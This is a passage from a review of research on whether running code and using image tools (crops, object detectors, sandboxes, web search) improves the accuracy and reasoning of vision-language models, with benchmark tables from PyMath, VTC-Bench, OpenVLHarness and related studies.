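On average, code raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, but the share of missing steps also rose, from 46.2% to 48.8%, and the average score for individual steps fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. Reasoning deteriorated for some models, but the average decline was small. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that the deterioration is consistent, but GPT-5 chose the solutions with code more often for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most in accuracy.

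It tended to be worse when a model made more tool calls. Harder problems probably lead to more calls, which may explain part of this. The errors also changed in kind, with fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic and more unjustified steps and assumptions.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read ten solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. They chose these solutions for their poor scores on the other measures, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is in general.

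They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a prompt instruction to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions better than the original ones with code slightly more often than not (52.7%), but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

The second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. Both responses in a pair reached the same answer, but the better one explained its steps while the other relied on code output. GPT-5 chose the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, or six problems, and the average score for individual steps fell slightly.

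PyMath contains no images, so it can't show whether access to code makes a model read a picture less carefully. Its standard of proof is also stricter than most questions about images require. Someone who asks for the growth shown in a sales chart needs only the right number. A search can also settle a problem completely if it covers every case, as VisTIRA's search of 1,176 pairs did.

As with the missing proof, program output for a question about an image can seem to support more than it establishes. It doesn't show that the values and the formula came from the picture, so there must be a separate reason to believe that they did.

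### Accepting a tool's output unchecked

*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests related behaviour with 680 questions that people would normally solve with several image-processing operations in a row, such as straightening an image, separating an object from its background and measuring its area. The 19 models could use 32 operations from OpenCV, a free image-processing library. They answered each question in three ways: directly, by writing Python, and by calling ready-made functions.

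| Model | No tools | Python | Ready-made functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 44.4% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 44.6% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 31.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 30.7% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| Thyme | 27.4% | 28.8% | 27.1% |
| DeepEyesV2 | 24.9% | 30.0% | 23.4% |

The larger commercial models gained more than Thyme did, so Guo and colleagues' results shouldn't be extended to every model. DeepEyesV2 gained 5 points when it wrote Python, the format closest to its training, and lost 1.5 points with unfamiliar functions.

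The gains also depended on the task. Python raised GPT-5.2's score from 35.2% to 50.5% on measurement and from 33.6% to 45.5% on mathematics, but only from 43.5% to 44.7% on counting. Gemini 3.0 Pro's counting score fell from 42.4% to 36.5%. These three categories have only 85 to 110 questions each, so changes of a few points may be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate two ways tool use failed. In one case, a model guessed coordinates, used them to draw a circle and a line on the image, and based its answer on the drawing, so the tool only made the guess look more precise. In the other, a model took an intermediate output as the answer without comparing it with the original image, and missed the object the question was about. They don't report how often either failure occurred.

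With the ready-made functions, GPT-5.2 averaged 13.2 calls per question, but only 2.2 of them were part of the chain of operations that produced its answer. Some of the others may still have helped, for instance if inspecting one crop led the model to look elsewhere.

Choosing the wrong tool was only part of the models' difficulty. Zhu and colleagues gave three models a list of the operations to use for each question, drafted by Gemini 3.0 Pro and checked by people. Scores rose only modestly for Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and hardly at all for DeepEyes, the predecessor of DeepEyesV2. A model with the right list still has to choose settings for each operation, such as a threshold for separating dark pixels from light ones, and interpret the result.

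A direct test of over-trust in the tool would return deliberately wrong outputs and count how often the model detected them. Guo and colleagues came closest by leaving outputs blank, but a missing number is much easier to detect than a plausible wrong one.

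## Current systems measured with tools on and off

The small models in the attribution tests gained almost nothing on mathematics from running code, but they are well behind current systems. Developers have since trained larger models to use code on images. The tools usually do more than calculate. They can enlarge part of a picture, draw on it, search the web or call an object detector, so a higher score with tools on isn't necessarily due to exact arithmetic.

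### Google's Agentic Vision

In January 2026, Google released Agentic Vision, a feature of its Gemini 3 Flash model. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a version of the loop between model and sandbox in which the code can crop, rotate or annotate the picture, or do a calculation. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images* notes that OpenAI's o3 already had similar abilities.

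Doshi, a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports a gain of 5% to 10% from code execution on most vision benchmarks. That figure covers crops and annotations as well as calculations, so it is weak evidence about exact arithmetic. At launch, the model enlarged small details automatically but needed an explicit prompt to do visual mathematics in code. A user who asked only for the growth shown in a chart might therefore have received a percentage that the model had worked out in text rather than code. Google planned to make code use automatic and extend the feature to other model sizes.

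In one of Doshi's examples, the model counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box around each one. The drawing makes it easier to see whether a finger has two boxes or none. But the model chooses where to put the boxes and can still miss a finger, so Doshi's phrase "pixel-perfect understanding" is too strong. In VTC-Bench, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored lower on counting with Python than without it.

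How much image tools help seems to depend on the model's training. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on VisualToolBench, a set of 1,204 hard tasks that require changing the image and combining the result with other tools. OpenAI's models benefited from manipulating images, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The best model, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, passed only 18.68% of the tasks. Three months later, Google reported a consistent gain for Gemini 3 Flash, which it had trained to zoom. The two results come from different tests, so they only suggest that the training made the difference.

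### The same models with and without Python

The clearest matched scores for large models come from Kimi (2026), the brand under which the Chinese company Moonshot AI releases its models. At the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores for five models on four visual tests, each with and without Python. The tests are CharXiv (scientific charts), MathVision (competition mathematics), MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions from many subjects, and ZeroBench, a small set of extremely hard visual puzzles. In each cell, the first score is without tools and the second is with Python:

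| Model | MMMU-Pro | CharXiv | MathVision | ZeroBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 81.6 → 83.4 | 84.8 → 91.3 | 94.3 → 97.8 | 23 → 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.2 → 86.5 | 88.9 → 93.5 | 94.8 → 98.6 | 23 → 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 → 84.6 | 84.6 → 89.1 | 95.8 → 97.8 | 17 → 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 89.9 | 86.7 → 97.1 | 17 → 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.2 → 83.2 | 84.1 → 89.0 | 92.2 → 96.8 | 22 → 41 |

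All 20 scores rose with tools on. The average gain was 2.9 points on MMMU-Pro, 6.0 on CharXiv and 4.9 on MathVision. On MathVision, Python removed about half to three quarters of the errors each model made without it.

Most of those errors probably weren't in calculation. Competition problems rarely need long sums, and these models are good at short ones. Python may have helped more by trying every case, as VisTIRA did in one problem, or by drawing a figure to test an idea. CharXiv also needs little arithmetic, so the gain there more plausibly came from enlarging part of a crowded chart. Kimi doesn't report what the code did. The models were already running at or near maximum reasoning effort, so lack of time to think is a less likely explanation.

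The gain of 17 to 23 points on ZeroBench looks much larger, but that score counts a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts is right, while the other columns give the average accuracy of a single attempt. Someone who asks once would see a smaller benefit.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched. According to Kimi's model card, Kimi K3 sampled from a slightly narrower range of likely tokens in the runs without tools. The Claude Fable 5 entries also allow fallback to another model. Neither detail is likely to explain a consistent rise across five models. Kimi published the GPT and Claude scores, so they may differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures.

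### Calculation separated from a closer look

*VLM-in-Sandbox* has results for smaller models, along with some evidence about what their tools did. In its full version, an image that the code generates stays on disk until the model asks to see it, and the model can view only two such images at a time. These are the scores on its two mathematics tests, WeMath and a 304-question version of MathVision:

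| Model | WeMath, no tools | WeMath, sandbox | MathVision, no tools | MathVision, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62.6% | 64.1% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.4% | 86.5% | 39.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.8% | 87.9% | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 45.2% | 65.8% | 24.7% | 29.6% |

Without tools, Qwen3.5-9B got 579 of the mathematics questions wrong, and with the sandbox it answered 331 of those correctly. In almost 96% of these corrected answers, the model never viewed an image that its code had made, so those corrections must have come from printed results or the extra rounds of reasoning rather than a closer look at the picture.

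The experiment can't separate those two causes, because the model had up to 20 steps with the sandbox and only one call without it. It also used roughly ten times as many tokens with the sandbox. Some of the tool-free scores also look too low. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat GPT-4.1-mini by almost 19 points on WeMath but trailed it on MathVision, so the direct prompt may have cut Gemini's reasoning short or led to answers in the wrong format. If so, Gemini's 23-point gain on MathVision overstates the benefit of code.

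Over all seven tests, which include photographs and general questions, the sandbox corrected 734 of Qwen3.5-9B's answers but made 411 right answers wrong, about 9% of the questions the model could already answer. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the average score over three runs fell from 75.0% to 71.6% with the sandbox. Many of those questions need only a direct answer, but the model went through long chains of crops and masks.

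In a local test with Qwen3.5-9B, a question took about 40 seconds in a simpler version of the sandbox that kept every generated image in view, including 0.82 seconds to create, start and remove the sandbox. Most of the delay came from the model and its tool calls, so a faster sandbox would hardly shorten it.

### Letting a detector do the counting

Python can count a list of objects, but something has to find them in the image first. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the AlphaApollo group) combines code with specialised vision software, giving a model nine tools. Five examine images by enlarging them, finding objects, reading text, estimating depth or tracing a camera's path. Three search the web, and one writes and runs Python.

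To count cabinets in a photograph, for example, the model sends the image and the word "cabinet" to an object detector such as SAM 3. The detector returns a box around each cabinet and can also return a mask that marks its pixels. The harness then gives the model the photograph with the labelled masks drawn on top, along with the number of objects detected.

The harness also saves the masks as data. To find how far away the cabinets are, the model can call the depth tool, which estimates a distance for every pixel, and then describe in words the calculation it needs, in this case the average depth inside each mask. A separate session of the same model writes a program to do the calculation. The program receives the saved masks and depths as variables, so the code doesn't have to list thousands of numbers. In one published example, the program combined the masks from two searches and corrected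 an undercount.

In the programs discussed so far, the model usually read a value such as 431 from the image and wrote it into the code. Here the measurements go straight from the detector to the program. This removes the risk that the model misreads or miscopies them, but the calculation still omits any object the detector misses.

Across 22 benchmarks, the harness raised the average scores of eight models by 9.7 to 12.6 points. Three of the benchmarks are especially relevant to counting and measuring. CountQA and FSC-147 test counting, and SparBench tests spatial reasoning, including distances in three dimensions. The first score in each cell is again without tools:

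| Model | CountQA | FSC-147 | SparBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0 → 48.6 | 15.3 → 37.7 | 39.6 → 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.7 → 64.1 | 19.0 → 39.4 | 47.0 → 46.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.2 → 67.0 | 28.2 → 41.5 | 52.1 → 58.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 → 86.4 | 44.0 → 46.1 | 63.7 → 68.2 |

The weaker models gained most in counting. On FSC-147, the four models' scores differed by up to 29 points without tools, but were all between 37.7 and 46.1 with the harness. As with Pelican, most of the gain came from the detector.

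Using a better model can still improve accuracy more than adding a detector. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.6 on CountQA with every tool available, while GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 with none. The harness removed about a quarter of Astra's remaining errors on that test. Astra's 2.1-point gain from the harness on FSC-147 is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models only once, whereas they averaged three runs for the Qwen models.

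Detectors are also less reliable on images that contain many objects. Zhou and colleagues had Kimi K3 diagnose 9,893 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures, and its labels matched human ones in 92% of a sample of 100. In the tasks that involve counting and locating objects, incorrect tool output was the main cause of 75% of the failures. These errors were concentrated in images with more than 25 objects, where the detector skipped some and merged others. Qwen3-VL-8B ignored a correct result or could not use it in only 3% to 8% of failures, depending on the type of task.

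The gains on SparBench were smaller, and Qwen3-VL-32B did not improve. A ready-made measuring program helped more than general access to tools. Zhou and colleagues had a coding agent study Qwen3-VL-8B's failures and build new tools from the existing ones, including some that calculate 3D distances and positions. These tools raised the model's SparBench score by a further 8.2 points. Rewriting the instructions instead of building tools lowered the score by 0.5 points. *VisualCoding* found a similar advantage for programs prepared in advance.

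### How much of the gain came from searching the web

The overall average includes six benchmarks that mostly test search, for example by asking the model to identify an obscure object and look up a fact about it. On one of these, MMSearch-Plus, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 28.0 to 53.7. Web search can supply a missing formula or the published data behind a chart, but it can't help a model read the label on a bar.

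Without those six benchmarks, the average gain would fall from 9.9 points to 8.0 for Astra and from 10.8 to 10.2 for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Both are still clear improvements, but about 56% of Luna's remaining gain comes from the five tests of counting and locating objects, where the detector can supply much of the answer.

None of the 22 benchmarks is a dedicated test of charts, financial tables or school mathematics. The nearest is HLE-VL, which consists of the questions with images from a very difficult academic exam. Luna gained 0.3 points on it and Astra gained 7.0. Overall, the benchmark results are good evidence for using detectors to count, but weak evidence about percentages, circuits or geometry.

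### A coding agent without the vision tools

Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Luna with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can run programs but isn't designed around visual tools. They repeated the comparison at several levels of reasoning effort and recorded the price of the tokens. Visual Sketchpad, an older harness that lets a model draw on images, is included too:

| GPT-6 Luna with | Score, medium effort | Cost per 1,000 questions | Score, maximum effort | Cost per 1,000 questions |
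|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.8 | $0.58 | 48.0 | $3.17 |
| Codex | 43.8 | $1.29 | 48.6 | $2.52 |
| Visual Sketchpad | 45.5 | $1.89 | 48.8 | $5.15 |
| OpenVLHarness | 56.5 | $0.92 | 60.1 | $2.99 |

At medium effort, Codex more than doubled the cost and lowered the score on 17 of the 22 benchmarks. On CountQA, it raised Luna's score from 55.2 to 58.3, but the full harness raised it to 67.0. At low effort, Codex did much worse than no tools (36.9 compared with 44.3), and it was slightly better only at maximum effort. Even a recent model therefore needs tools suited to images as well as the ability to run code.

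Spending longer on each question can't be the only reason Luna does better with the harness in the table, though it could be for the gains reported in VLM-in-Sandbox. Without tools at maximum effort, Luna scored 8.5 points lower than with the harness at medium effort, and its tokens cost more than three times as much. More thinking doesn't seem to compensate for an inability to find the objects. On the five counting and locating tests, going from medium to maximum effort without tools raised Luna's score only from 25.4 to 27.2, while it scored 43.7 with the harness at medium effort.

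These prices exclude the cost of running the detectors and searching the web. The harness might be cheap for a company that already has a detector running, but someone who needs to count the screws in one photograph would have to set up much more software than a Python interpreter.

### When tools make answers worse

How the harness presents its results matters a lot. Zhou and colleagues built it up in stages with two Qwen3-VL models. These averages give equal weight to four groups of tasks, so they differ from the averages over 22 benchmarks:

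| Version | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Tools with raw output | 40.8 | 45.6 |
| Full tool descriptions and readable output added | 44.2 | 48.8 |
| Saved data added, but generated images only described | 44.9 | 49.1 |
| Full harness, with reusable images | 47.1 | 52.5 |

(Zhou and colleagues write that the last step added 3.1 and 4.5 points, but their scores give 2.2 and 3.4.)

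For counting and locating objects, most of the benefit came from giving the model a detector. Raw tools raised the 8B model's score in that group from 27.5 to 41.7. In the group with general questions and hallucination tests, raw tools lowered its score from 58.0 to 52.4, and only the full harness improved it, to 59.8. One reason may be that a raw mask arrives as a compressed code for thousands of pixels, so the model can't see what the detector found as it can in a labelled picture.

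Even the full harness lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on FREAK-VQA, a hallucination test, from 44.7 to 37.1. Two other harnesses also lowered it. The larger models all improved, from 44.1 to 48.2 for Qwen3-VL-32B, from 41.7 to 51.9 for Luna and from 63.2 to 73.3 for Astra. The small model's main problems in this group of tasks were failing to call a useful tool and reasoning badly.

New tools that made the model decide explicitly whether something was visible added 4.5 points on FREAK-VQA, which would bring its score to about 41.6, below its score without tools. Leaving the tools off may be the safest way to reduce this kind of hallucination in a model of this size. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the harness made almost no difference (36.4 without tools and 36.8 with them).

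Training a model to use tools doesn't guarantee a better result. DeepEyesV2, whose tool calls had no net benefit in the attribution tests on mathematics, averaged 25.0 over the 22 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was developed from, averaged 33.5 with OpenVLHarness and no further training. DeepEyesV2 had no comparable set of detectors, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the training.

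### Right once in eight attempts

*Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers*, a study from the company Prime Intellect's RL Residency, measures both whether a tool lets a model solve new problems and whether it makes the model more reliable on old ones. An average score doesn't separate these effects. The study's harness lets a model crop, enlarge and measure an image. According to 杨 (2026), in *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架*, a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers tested four Qwen models and GPT-6 Luna on WorldBench, a set of 2,000 visual questions. They recorded pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt, and pass@8, the share answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts.

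*Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (Zhang and Khattab, 2026) proposes that a good harness for a text model divides the work so that each call to the model looks familiar. Compositional generalisation means solving an unfamiliar problem by combining familiar ones. For an image, the harness might turn a question about a crowded diagram into several questions about small crops.

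With the harness, pass@8 rose clearly for the Qwen models, but pass@1 stayed the same or fell slightly. A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model always solves half the questions on a test and never solves the other half, so that pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. If tools raise its chance on each hard question from 0 to 10% but lower it on each easy one from 100% to 90%, pass@1 is still 50%. But the chance of solving a hard question at least once in eight attempts is now

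1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

and pass@8 for the whole test rises to about 78%.

A higher pass@8 can also come from more varied guessing. Random guessing among four options produces at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time. The Qwen results therefore don't prove that the harness enabled the model to solve new problems. A user who asked only once would have seen no benefit.

GPT-6 Luna did gain on both measures once its reasoning effort was at least medium. At the second-highest setting, xhigh, the harness raised these scores:

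| GPT-6 Luna | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 57.1% | 63.5% |
| Pass@8 | 75.4% | 82.4% |

A gain of 6.4 points in a single attempt is hard to attribute to guessing. For comparison, the highest average on the *WorldBench* leaderboard is 64.0, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark's developers used that model when choosing questions, which may have put it at a disadvantage. With more reasoning effort, Luna also cropped and enlarged images more often and took more steps. It may have needed the extra effort to use the tools consistently, much as Codex became useful only at the maximum setting.

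WorldBench mixes calculation with recognition, general knowledge and spatial relations, so these figures don't measure how many wrong numbers the tools corrected. The gap between pass@1 and pass@8 was 18.9 points with the harness and 18.3 without it. Many questions that were never answered correctly without the harness were answered correctly with it in some attempts but not in others.
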